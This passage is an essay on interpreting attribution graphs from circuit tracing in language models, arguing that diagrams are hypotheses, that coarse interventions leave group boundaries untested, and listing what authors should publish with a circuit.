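The predictions in step 6 matter more than either score. It is fairly harmless for two people to choose different "Texas" features if they correctly predict the same effects. When both predict the wrong effects from identical diagrams, they probably share a mistaken expectation about the model.

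### Hypotheses and plausible stories

Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses. On that view, it doesn't matter much whether someone found the Texas step by careful tracing or by a lucky guess, so long as an experiment could show that they were wrong. Human judgement is then used to decide what is worth testing, as in other sciences.

They also argue that graphs can save work. Without a graph, a researcher has to guess a mechanism and build a test for each guess, so the total work is roughly the number of guesses times the work per test. A graph can reduce the number of guesses even if many of its suggestions fail. It can also contradict what the researcher expected, as it did with the planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But they acknowledge that they didn't preregister their hypotheses or run a blinded comparison, so their claim that the graphs revealed mechanisms they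 wouldn't have guessed is subjective.

The diagrams are open to suspicion because they are much more detailed than the tests. Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as very coarse, because they usually change a whole group and check only the direction of the effects. Such a test can show that a group matters, but not whether its name and boundaries are right. In the invented Dallas graph, suppressing the "Texas" box should weaken "Austin" wherever the person puts the "Texas cities" feature, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one of the three diagrams. The person would have to test the cities feature separately.

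An intervention also has to take place in the original model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* ran all its experiments with transcoders in place and compared the outputs qualitatively, which is weaker evidence.

Some parts of the diagram therefore deserve more trust than others. The swap that produced "Sacramento" tested the claim that something about Texas helps determine the answer, and the result supported it. Nobody has tested most of the group boundaries, or most of the decisions about what to leave out, in the same way. They are the annotator's reading of the graph, and another reading might fit the same experiments.

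### What to publish with a circuit

Readers can tell the tested parts of a diagram from the rest only if its author records the decisions behind it. The record should include:

- **Prompts:** how many the author tried, how many gave a usable graph, and why they chose this one.
- **Settings:** the model, transcoders, library version, target tokens and pruning thresholds, and any nodes that the author kept or removed by hand.
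- **Errors:** whether the graph includes error nodes. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, one passage describes an error node and another leaves it out of the list of node types, so readers can't be sure what the graphs contain.
- **Annotated graph:** a working link that shows every feature in every group, with the replacement score for the full graph, the pruned graph and the finished diagram.
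- **Omissions:** the most influential nodes and edges that aren't in the diagram, with a reason for each.
- **Annotators:** who made the labels and groups, how long they took, what answer they expected, and whether a second person repeated any of the work.
- **Order of work:** which labels, groups and predictions the author fixed before running interventions.
- **Interventions:** every test and its settings, including those with no effect, and whether the tests ran on the original model.
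- **Close calls:** features that could reasonably have gone in another group, and how the arrows would change if they did.
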